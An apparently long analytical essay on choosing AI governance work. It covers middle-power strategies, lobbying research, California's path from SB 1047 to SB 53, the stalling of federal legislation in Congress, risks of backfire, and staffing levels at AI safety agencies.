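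Several writers think middle powers could do more by combining their positions in the supply chain. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to a later essay by Leicht, guywj proposes a coalition that would pool the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, South Korea's memory chips and Japan's semiconductor equipment, along with assets such as Canadian and Norwegian energy. guywj concedes that ASML alone has given Europe almost no leverage, because the United States can retaliate through trade, finance and military protection. A coalition might be harder to intimidate, but Washington could offer each member a separate deal.

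This coalition would seek access to American models rather than safer models, which affects its chances of success. Leicht told 80,000 Hours in June that a well-coordinated group could use the same supplies to secure American chips, although in January he had dismissed the idea of forcing safety concessions from the United States. These views are compatible because American companies earn money when they sell chips and models to allies, so Washington gives up relatively little by allowing the sales. A limit on development would cost those companies a great deal, so forcing one would take a correspondingly larger threat.

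*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a possible larger threat. Its proposed treaty would take effect once the signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with countries outside the treaty. If a country continued dangerous research, they would escalate to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. Leicht calls the plan honest about what success would take, but politically impossible, because each member would gain so much by defecting.

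The population threshold is also harder to reach than the economic one. The EU and Britain together produce about a fifth of the world's output but only have around 6 per cent of its people. The treaty would therefore need India, or several other populous countries, most of which have taken little part in talks about AI safety. According to the proposal, economic pressure may also fail if a superpower believes it is close to superintelligence, so a coalition that took ten years to form might be too late.

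Franklin (2026), writing on the EA Forum in February, argues that the quarrel between Europe and the United States over Greenland might make China more willing to listen to European proposals on AI. China had little reason to trust these proposals while Europe sided with Washington on almost everything, but European governments now act more independently. Franklin suggests that middle powers develop shared procedures for AI accidents and shared warning signs that risks have become too high. If China accepted these, American companies that favour caution would have a better argument at home, and a US president elected in 2028 might join.

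Franklin admits that the argument depends on a lot of hope. Since then, the United States and China have agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI, which makes common procedures more plausible but leaves less for a go-between to do. A diplomat who accepts Franklin's argument would probably be more useful preparing technical proposals that both governments could adopt than carrying messages between them.

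### Countries that are not yet in the discussion

Leicht writes mainly about rich countries. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, agreed with much of the January essay in an online discussion but thought it overlooked that hardly any Nigerians take part in the meetings where governments and researchers discuss AI rules, even though the country has 220 million people and a strong financial technology industry. On this view, Nigeria has to get into those meetings before it can choose between global and national goals.

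Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, but none was African, according to Schwab and colleagues. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. At home, though, Nigeria and Kenya are drafting some of the strictest duties for AI providers in the study's sample. A legal expert in Abuja might be able to shape a whole bill, even if foreign developers have less reason to fear it than an EU law.

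Oladimeji also rejects the choice between national interest and global safety. Nigerian officials respond poorly to warnings about human extinction, but immediately understand the danger that foreign companies will profit from Nigerian work and data while Nigeria bears the disruption. An official who learns about misuse and failures of oversight for national reasons can use the same knowledge in international negotiations. This is plausible for training and advice, but less so for decisions that force a government to choose between its own interests and global safety, such as whether to risk American retaliation over a safety rule.

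### Defence depends on access to foreign models

Leicht's programme still partly depends on Washington. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he argues that these countries need access to the best foreign defensive technology to be safe. For example, a security team may need a frontier model to find the flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do. In May, Leicht (2026) predicted on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. The US government's order against Anthropic the following month confirmed his prediction, and Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations.

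*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a state can lose access to the best AI models for its own defence while it faces attackers who have models nearly as good. Attackers avoid the same restriction if they can download their models. Few countries apart from the United States and China have the computing power to build a replacement quickly.

Someone who chooses to prepare a country may therefore still need contacts in the United States. Leicht thinks allies could realistically get an ordinary commercial guarantee, under which a company sells them the same models it sells to Americans. Restricted models with strong hacking abilities would be harder to get, because Washington would want to check each foreign user's security and links to China. A Korean or Australian official who can set up those checks might do as much for national defence as one who writes the defence plan.

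### Three programmes for middle powers

*The Race Worth Winning*, a February 2026 paper by Leicht and former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, argues that middle powers have already lost the race to build frontier AI but can still lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. A summary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, lists four problems to solve: how to guarantee access to imported models, how to reform public services to use AI, which part of the AI economy a country can specialize in, and how to support citizens when income moves from wages to foreign companies.

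Leicht has since told 80,000 Hours that a country could offer to host a large data centre, with about a gigawatt of power ready in one to two years, in return for the same commercial access that Americans get. He would make such deals with the AI companies so that they have a reason to lobby Washington for their foreign customers. He has also estimated that a coalition would need about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier model. He is not yet convinced that it should try, and he expects it won't.

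Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a two-stage plan for middle powers. They would first keep as much economic and military strength as they can, using data centres, investments in AI companies and support for American foreign policy to secure access, while keeping open the option of supplying China instead. The second stage is a backup in which they would demand that any American superintelligence be built to refuse orders to crush other countries. Forethought admits that a binding version of this would require the United States to give AI permanent control over its own military, which Americans might consider insane. This stage tries to shape frontier AI, so Leicht's doubts about leverage apply to it too.

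Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly buy and develop AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where customers may pay more for a supplier they trust. It advises against using chip supplies as a threat, because this would provoke the confrontation these countries need to avoid. The plan's weakness is that it would require several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

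| Programme | How it treats supply-chain chokepoints | Jobs it implies |
|---|---|---|
| **Leicht and Ball** | Hold one that the AI economy needs | Public-service reform, contracts for model access, industrial policy, tax and labour economics |
| **Forethought** | Be ready to sell to China if the US denies access | Trade diplomacy, data-centre planning, public investment, research on verifying what an AI will refuse |
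| **Brookings** | Keep them, but do not threaten to use them | Joint procurement, industrial engineering, cloud and data standards, public finance |

Most of these jobs are in finance, trade and industry ministries, which people from AI safety may not think of as AI governance employers. ASML's record partly supports Brookings's caution, since owning a unique technology brought Europe more American pressure. However, Forethought's plan depends on several countries making a threat together, which nobody has tried yet.

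None of the three programmes is mainly about making frontier models safer. Leicht suggests they could help indirectly, because losing control of AI would partly result from reckless decisions, which are less likely if several countries can withhold chips or computing power. He says he can't trace this effect step by step. Forethought lists ways the work could instead increase risk, such as by leading to war, speeding up the AI race or making biological weapons harder to control. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control has only a weak reason to prefer this work for its effect on developers.

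### A Canadian's choice

Suppose a Canadian policy analyst has two job offers in Ottawa. An advocacy group wants someone to lobby for a Canadian law that would require frontier developers to test their models and limit dangerous ones. A federal security agency wants someone to help hospitals, banks and power companies prepare for AI-assisted attacks. The salaries are similar, and the analyst would be good at either job.

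The choice depends partly on where an analyst thinks the danger comes from. National defences help against criminals who use AI to attack Canadian computers, even if no other country acts. They would do little against a superintelligence that had escaped human control, so an analyst who fears this most has a strong reason to want influence over developers.

But the analyst also needs to judge whether a Canadian law would change what developers do. Canada has about 2 per cent of the world's economy, and a company that already complies with the EU's AI Act might not need to change anything. The law would matter more if it went further than the EU's, if other countries copied it, or if it were part of a common position among middle powers.

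An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose safer conduct by all frontier developers is worth 10,000 units of good and a strong Canadian law would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing it about, so R for the law is 10. Suppose R for good national defences is 5. If the analyst could make the law 1 percentage point more likely by lobbying, or the defences 3 points more likely by taking the security job, the lobbying would be worth 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 units and the job 5 × 0.03 = 0.15.

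The security job comes out narrowly ahead. The lobbying is worth nearly seven times as much as the security job if the chance that the law changes developers' conduct is 1 in 100, but only a fifteenth as much if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so two sensible people with the same values could easily choose different jobs.

The 3 points for the security job are doubtful too. Leicht expects governments that understand the threat to have little choice but to pay for defences. If so, Canada would build most of them even without the analyst, whose work would make them somewhat earlier or better. But his claim about credibility counts against the lobbying job. If officials stop trusting people who have lobbied for rules on American companies, that job might close off later work on national security, which would make its real value lower than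 0.1.

The analyst might also look for work that serves both goals. Schwab and colleagues found that Canada has a body that evaluates AI models, but no rule that requires anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. A reporting rule would give Canada's defenders early warning of new attacks and show regulators how developers respond when their models fail. Ministers could support it for purely national reasons, so Leicht's objections would apply less to it than to a law that limits what American companies may build.

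Part of this might not need an act of parliament. Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators in several countries get banks to follow non-binding guidance on AI, because the banks already answer to them and expect questions at the next inspection. The analyst could propose the same for Canadian banks. But such guidance would cover only the banks' own use of AI, so nobody would have to report a model failure in a hospital.

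## Whether work can change policy, and whether it can do harm

The Canadian analyst's calculations used invented figures for how much each job would change Canadian policy. Nobody can measure that effect in advance, but a newcomer can find facts about an institution, most of them public, that make a high or low figure more believable.

### Six questions about an institution

How likely work is to change policy depends on what an institution has the power to do, how many others can block it, and whether it has a decision to make soon. It also depends on how well organised the opposition is, whether officials want outside help, and whether anyone will carry out the decision. 80,000 Hours distinguishes formal powers, such as the authority to restrict chip exports, from informal ones, such as setting agendas or coordinating agencies. It suggests asking whether an institution controls money or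 rules directly, or can reliably influence those that do.

The table answers the six questions for two American institutions at the start of December 2026: the California Department of Technology, which offered a fellowship on frontier AI safety, and Congress, where the FRONTIER Act is a leading bill on frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the department's duties under SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes where the FRONTIER Act stands.

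| Question | California Department of Technology | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| **What can it do?** | Advise the legislature every year on which developers SB 53 should cover | Pass laws that bind the whole country |
| **Who can block it?** | Nobody can stop the advice, but both houses and the governor must agree to act on it | Committees, either chamber, 41 of the 100 senators, or the president |
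| **Is a decision pending?** | First report due by 1 January 2027 | A sponsor is rewriting the bill |
| **Who is against it?** | Trade associations already dispute the law's revenue threshold | Technology companies want one national rule, while some state legislators want to keep their own |
| **Do officials want help?** | They have to consult academics, companies and open-source developers | More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus |
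| **Will anyone carry it out?** | The report is compulsory, but acting on it is not | Much would depend on the Commerce Department, which answers to the president |

Someone who knows how to measure the computing power used in training could plausibly influence the department's advice within months, though legislators may ignore that advice. Changing one line of the FRONTIER Act would require persuading many more people, but the change would apply nationwide.

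Newcomers tend to neglect the last question in the table. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster for researchers, but work on it starts only if the legislature funds it. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports and publish a yearly summary starting in January 2027. An official in that office can affect whether the reports lead to anything, long after the bill's campaigners have moved on.

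### What political scientists have measured

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in US federal policy for about four years. Earlier research often looked at famous fights or bills that reached a vote, which makes lobbying seem more effective than it is. To get a fairer sample, Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations from official lobbying reports, giving the busiest ones more weight, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the latest issue they had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

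After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. Policy usually stayed the same, but when it did change, the change was usually significant. Lobbying often went on for years, and on 62 issues it began before the researchers' initial two-year study period and continued after it.

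Money made little difference. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of the issues where anyone spent anything, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless, because rich organisations usually had poorer allies and rich opponents, and existing policy already reflected what they had won before. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 where the side that wanted change was much richer, and on one of the seven where the defenders of existing policy were much richer.

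The administration's position mattered far more. In the study's statistical model, an existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29 per cent if it was. Some of this difference may arise because presidents choose issues on which they expect to win. Presidents were active on only about a third of the issues.

Other research finds that wealthy groups have more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book by Baumgartner and colleagues with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 top interest groups and ten heavily lobbying industries on more than 2,000 policy questions. Those positions predicted government policy substantially better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true, because Gilens and Page compared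 powerful groups with the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared lobbies with one another. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the evidence, gives a probability of about 60 per cent that lobbying more than one's opponents slightly increases the chance of winning. It also warns that the evidence on lobbying is considerably worse than the evidence in other parts of social science.

These findings may not fully apply to AI. The 98 issues come from one country more than twenty years ago, and most of them involved Congress. Nearly all concerned existing programmes, whose officials and beneficiaries knew what they stood to lose. There was no such programme when California's legislators first took up frontier AI, although developers did have their freedom from regulation to defend. AI is also unusually prominent. In one exit poll after the November midterms, 56 per cent of voters called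 AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But prominence is weak grounds for optimism, since Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relation between how much attention an issue got and whether policy changed.

The study's overall rate is still a reasonable starting point for an American federal proposal. About four in ten issues had some policy change after four years. The difference one more advocate makes to that chance will be much smaller. Some of the changes were also ones that advocates had spent years trying to prevent.

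### Who can block a change, and where advocates go instead

A veto player is a person or body that can stop a change by refusing to agree to it. Veto player theory predicts less change where there are more veto players or where they disagree more. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) tested this on about 5,600 important measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 countries. In coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, a wider ideological gap between the most distant parties significantly reduced the government's ability to introduce reforms.

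This supports counting the veto players and also checking how far apart they are. The study's measure of distance is the part that applies least well to AI, where opinions don't follow the usual left-right division. For example, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have jointly proposed making developers liable for hacking by AI agents. Two parties that are far apart on taxes may be close on incident reporting, so a newcomer has to look up what each veto player has said about the proposal itself. The study also covers European parliaments, so it provides little direct evidence about an American president facing a hostile Congress.

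Advocates who can't get past the veto players in one place may try another, which political scientists call venue shopping. *Shopping in the political arena* used a survey of charter school advocates in three US states to examine how groups choose between state and local government. Advocates preferred lawmakers who shared their views, but most also went wherever lawmakers were already working on the issue, and limited resources kept them from going everywhere.

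The fight over state AI laws looks similar, with the large difference that some participants have the resources to pursue it in several venues at once. People who want to override these laws have tried Congress, an executive order, the courts and the Federal Trade Commission. Safety advocates who lose in California's legislature have fewer alternatives, because SB 53 stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

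### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The best-documented AI case comes from California. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards before training, including a way to shut the model down. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill became the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists and unnerved senior Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature still passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

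In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. StateScoop reports that he also vetoed the bill for fear of driving talent and investment out of California. But he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only law might well be justified. He then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models.

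Wiener returned with SB 53 early in 2025 and said he was closely following the group's work. The group published its final report in June, and according to Tech Policy Press, his office then changed the bill to match the recommendations more closely. Amendments in September made the bill milder still. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

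| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the September amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks** | Yes | No | No |
| **Independent audits** | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| **Who could change which developers the law covers** | A new state board | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| **Largest penalty** | 10 per cent of the cost of computing power for training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

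Anthropic supported the new bill. In its letter, the company called the earlier attempt too prescriptive and said SB 53 would write into law what Anthropic and several competitors already did. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener used the same point to argue for the bill, saying it would give companies a level playing field. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His office presented the law as both protecting the public and helping the industry (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

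### Who made the difference

Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 with Encode and the Secure AI Project. Its press release, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), announced the end of a multi-year campaign that it had led with Wiener and the other two sponsors. The release is good evidence that the group took part, but a donor can't learn from it what would have happened without the group.

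Some contributions are easier to identify. Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom vetoed the first, commissioned the report that shaped the second, and could have vetoed the second bill too. The opponents' influence is also unusually visible, because anyone can compare the text before and after the September amendments. The sponsors probably did much of their work in private, by helping with drafts, finding allies or answering legislators' questions. The committee's list of supporters has more than 50 names, including three for Encode alone, but it doesn't show which ones changed a vote.

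The two bills also differed in several ways. The second required much less of developers, followed the advice of experts the governor had chosen, and had the support of a leading developer. Any of these differences might have been enough to get it signed, but one vetoed bill and one signed bill are too few to tell which mattered.

A funder who wants a better estimate could look for a clause that appears in a group's memo before it appears in the bill, then ask legislative staff who else had suggested it. Even a clear answer would show only where the idea came from, and another group might have proposed the same clause a month later if the first group hadn't.

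It is equally hard to say whether SB 1047 failed. Newsom set up the working group because he had vetoed the bill, so people who campaigned for SB 1047 may have helped to bring about SB 53, but he might have wanted a milder law anyway. The audits that California dropped in 2025 became law in Illinois in 2026, though this doesn't show that Illinois got the idea from California.

### Congress as a comparison

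Congress faced the same technology and many of the same lobbyists, but it has passed no comprehensive AI law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

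Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but no such law followed.

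The midterms then changed who can block federal legislation. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump can still veto whatever passes. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

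Congress has passed neither the federal safety rules that supporters want nor the override of state laws that some companies want. This fits the finding that defenders of existing policy usually win, whichever side is richer. It also fits veto player theory. Democrats controlled both houses of California's legislature and the governor's office, so the main obstacle to SB 53 was one governor who had explained his objections in writing.

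Congress is far from a perfect control because it differs from California's legislature in many ways, and a federal law would have to settle what happens to 50 states' rules. SB 1047 is a better comparison for SB 53 because both bills had the same author and went to the same governor in the same state. The slow progress is also specific to Congress, since the executive branch took a frontier model off the market within hours in June.

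### Whether powerful places are harder to change

If companies lobby hardest where governments have most power over them, AI governance work should tend to be harder where it is more relevant. A government may also be receptive partly because it has no AI companies to upset. Baumgartner and colleagues found some support for the first idea. When one side of an issue had more resources, the other tended to have more too (a correlation of about 0.4), because groups join a fight when their rivals look likely to win.

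American states provide a rough test, with mixed results. California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies and still passed a law. Connecticut has far less power over frontier developers, and its governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade association had asked for a veto. In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill with requirements much like those in California's SB 53, but he plans to bring it back in the coming session. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. It replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, and a privacy group complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

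Four states are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample. But their results don't fit the idea that powerful places are simply harder to change, since policy efforts succeeded in California and failed in Utah. Colorado's experience also suggests that well-funded opponents will fight a costly rule even in a less important place.

A proposal's cost to companies seems to explain its success or failure better than where it is proposed. The demanding bill failed and the milder one passed in the same state, under the same governor. In New York, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the version that takes effect in January allows up to $1 million. The direction of a proposal matters too. An outsider who wants the opposite of what the president wants may achieve nothing at the White House, however fast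 it can act.

A person can estimate Δ only for a particular change at a particular office, so the question "Is Washington tractable?" has no useful answer. They also have to estimate relevance and tractability together, because people often make a change more tractable by asking for less. SB 53 was easier to pass than SB 1047 partly because it will change less about what developers do.

### How the work can backfire

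Δ can be negative even when the work is well intended. As in the debate about the EU, some people worry that a safety rule will slow careful developers while a rival catches up. Trade associations made a related complaint about SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They pointed out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model. But rules differ enormously in how much time they take. A developer that already publishes its safety framework loses very little time if a rule requires it to, whereas a ban on release could use up much of the short American lead over China. Before supporting a rule, a newcomer can check which developers it covers and ask an engineer how much work it would add. The objection about delay is weak if the rule would add only a few days.

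A warning can also encourage what it warns about. An official who hears that advanced AI could decide wars may conclude that their country should build it first. This risk was a stronger reason to stay silent when few officials had thought about AI. American and Chinese leaders now discuss AI with each other, so another briefing in Washington or Beijing is unlikely to give anybody the idea. A briefing at a smaller country's defence ministry still might.

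Alarm has also led politicians towards restraint. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new safety agency exists. It would be very hard to show that a particular warning had started a race, because governments have many other reasons to want powerful AI. One precaution is to rehearse a briefing with somebody who cares more about national strength than about safety, and ask what they would do next. If they would start a weapons programme, the briefing needs changing. Advocates can often ask for incident reporting without mentioning superintelligence.

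Politicisation is a harder problem. Once a scientific question affects a political fight, people have reason to pay for research that helps their side, as tobacco companies did. AI has already become an election issue, so nobody can keep it out of politics by staying quiet. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that policy changed about as often on partisan issues as on others. The greater danger may be that partisan successes don't last. In one of their 98 cases, President Clinton's officials restricted the land that mining companies could use for processing ore, and President George W. Bush's appointees withdrew the policy.

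SB 53 had support from both parties (Economic Security Project, 2025), and the new AI safety caucus in the House also has members from both. Trahan now has to choose between a stronger bill and a Republican partner, whose help might matter when the bill reaches a Republican president. 80,000 Hours warns that a job or a political donation can tie an individual to one party for years. That may be worth it for someone who wants to work in Congress, where nearly everyone picks a side, but it is bad to make that commitment by accident. Before taking the job or donating, a newcomer can ask a few people from the other party whether they would still take a meeting afterwards.

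A reputation made in one place can hurt allies in another, as Leicht argues about safety advocates who seem to want European rules for American companies. California's SB 53 is some evidence against a strong version of this claim. The committee wrote in its analysis that the bill drew inspiration from the EU's AI Act, and the bill still became law. But Democrats dominate California, and the same sentence might do real damage in a Republican congressional office. Advocates in Brussels can easily check for this risk by showing a public statement to a couple of American groups before releasing it and asking whether those groups would have to defend themselves against it.

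Successfully campaigning for a weak national law can also do harm, because the law might replace stronger state laws or prevent new ones, and legislators might then consider the problem solved. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so other states could not have copied Illinois's audit requirement. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objects even to a temporary ban on state laws, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Supporters of a national law can reply that it would cover developers in every state, and that Trahan's new version would let stricter state laws stand. Before campaigning for such a bill, it is worth reading its clause on state laws first.

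Opponents can give useful advice, and many already have. The committee's analysis of SB 53 reprints much of the trade associations' letter, so someone drafting a similar bill for another state can quickly learn the likely objections. Some are self-interested, but others are practical, such as the point that a developer may not know all the facts 15 days after an incident.

A newcomer can also begin with work that is easy to reverse. If someone sends the California Department of Technology a poor suggestion about how to define a frontier model, its staff can ignore it, and the sender loses a week of work. A national advertising campaign that made the same mistake would be much harder to take back.

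## How crowded the work already is

A suggestion to the California Department of Technology is more useful if nobody else has made it. If ten engineers have already explained how to measure the computing power used in training, an eleventh letter will probably repeat them. Much AI governance work is like this, because the first people to arrive take the most useful tasks.

### Diminishing returns

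A simple way to model this is to assume that results grow with the natural logarithm of the number of people at work. Going from *n* people to *n* + 1 then adds ln((*n* + 1) ÷ *n*), which is close to 1 ÷ *n* for large groups:

- from 5 people to 6: ln(6/5) = 0.182
- from 100 people to 101: ln(101/100) = 0.010

Each time a group doubles in size, it gains the same amount, so five recruits do as much for a group of five as a hundred do for a group of a hundred. The sixth person therefore adds about 18 times as much as the hundred-and-first. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the units are arbitrary.

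This is the same factorisation into importance, tractability and neglectedness, with tractability assumed to stay constant however many people work on the problem. The curve is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and it fails for an empty field, where it implies that the first worker is infinitely valuable.

It also fails where people achieve almost nothing until there are enough of them. The proposed treaty against superintelligence, for example, would bind its signatories only once enough of them had signed. Public agencies can have a minimum useful size too. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that CAISI, the US testing centre, would need $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. CAISI had about $15 million. If these estimates are right, the next few people CAISI hires could add more than the last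 few did. IFP also thinks that work on backdoors and on models' resistance to attack could use many more people before returns diminish, because the research problems are still open.

A well-staffed team can still lack a particular skill. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole office ran it, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A good manager would probably have helped the unit more then than another engineer. The Commission then appointed a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, so the unit may now need a senior specialist more than another administrator.

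The model also overrates places that are empty because nobody could achieve anything there, such as Californian city councils, which SB 53 bars from regulating frontier models. A newcomer who finds an empty field can ask people who considered it why they went elsewhere. A lack of money is a much more hopeful reason than a lack of power.

### How many people work where

The best counts are for government bodies, and even these disagree. An official reply reported by Agence Europe put the AI Office's safety unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the number as 36, and tportal gave it as 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* quoted a researcher's estimate of about 35. The official figure may include support staff, or people may have joined or left between the counts.

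The disagreement hardly matters for a newcomer. Under the logarithmic model, one more person adds 0.027 to a unit of 36 and 0.025 to a unit of 40. Counting the whole office of about 140 instead of the unit matters much more, because the next person then adds only 0.007.

Several people think the unit is far too small. Dagens PS says the work will probably take more than 150 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. But the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July. If they all joined the safety unit, the unit would roughly double in size, and under the logarithmic model the next recruit would add about half as much value as before.

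Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. A 2026 New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gives roughly 100 employees. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff, since the institute says it has more than 100 of them. The institute spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the government promised it another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

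CAISI is much smaller than the British institute, which had more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July. If the British total is still about 250, CAISI has at most about 80 people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of the British one. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts part of a loan on top of CAISI's yearly $10 million. ABC News also reports that the centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. A capable director might contribute more than several testers would, if the White House let the director stay.

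Counts of independent groups are rougher. A landscape review by Michael Dickens identified 77 organisations working on AI policy and advocacy or on AI's effects on animals, but they range widely in size. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* that it would build up a larger presence in Washington during 2026, so a count from last year would put some of its people in the wrong country. Its training programmes have sent people to the US Senate and the British institute, so anyone who adds up fellows and government staff from different years may count the same person twice.

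Technology companies have many more people in Brussels than any of these bodies. *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* (Digital Watch) gives an estimate of 890 full-time technology lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. The industry's yearly lobbying spending rose from €113 million to €151 million over the same period. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated the spending from the EU's transparency register. Meta had the largest budget, at €10 million, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025).

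Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* gives €73 million for 2026. That figure comes from LobbyControl's *The EU corporate lobby league 2026* (2026), which covers only lobbyists with budgets of at least €1 million, so it doesn't show that spending collapsed. Among those lobbyists, large technology companies spent more than any other sector, including banking.

Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the US federal government, and Meta reported about $24 million for 2024, more than twice its budget in Brussels. Neither the Brussels figures nor Meta's US filings separate AI from other lobbying topics, such as competition law and online advertising.

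### Which people to count

Suppose an engineer in Brussels wants the AI Office to test frontier models more strictly. The city's 890 technology policy lobbyists don't do that work, so adding them to the safety unit's 40 people would wrongly make the next person look about 23 times less valuable than counting the unit alone.

| People in Brussels | Number | Do they share the engineer's aim? | Effect on what the engineer adds |
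|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Office's safety unit** | Over 40 | Yes | Lowers it, unless the engineer has a skill the unit lacks |
| **Rest of the AI Office** | About 100 | Some do, but they have other tasks | Small |
| **Technology lobbyists** | 890 | Mostly not | Could raise or lower it |

People with the same aim reduce each other's value only if they can do each other's work. Two engineers who both want to write the same test each add less because the other is there, whereas a lawyer who drafts requests for information makes an engineer who can read the answers more useful.

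Opponents can make success less likely, but also make a good reply more valuable. Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch, and AI rules were often on the agenda. An official who has heard ten times that a safety test would take months could learn a lot from the first engineer to explain that it takes a week. But if the official's superiors have already promised the companies that there will be no new tests, the same explanation achieves nothing. Companies are also sometimes allies on particular points, as Anthropic was on SB 53.

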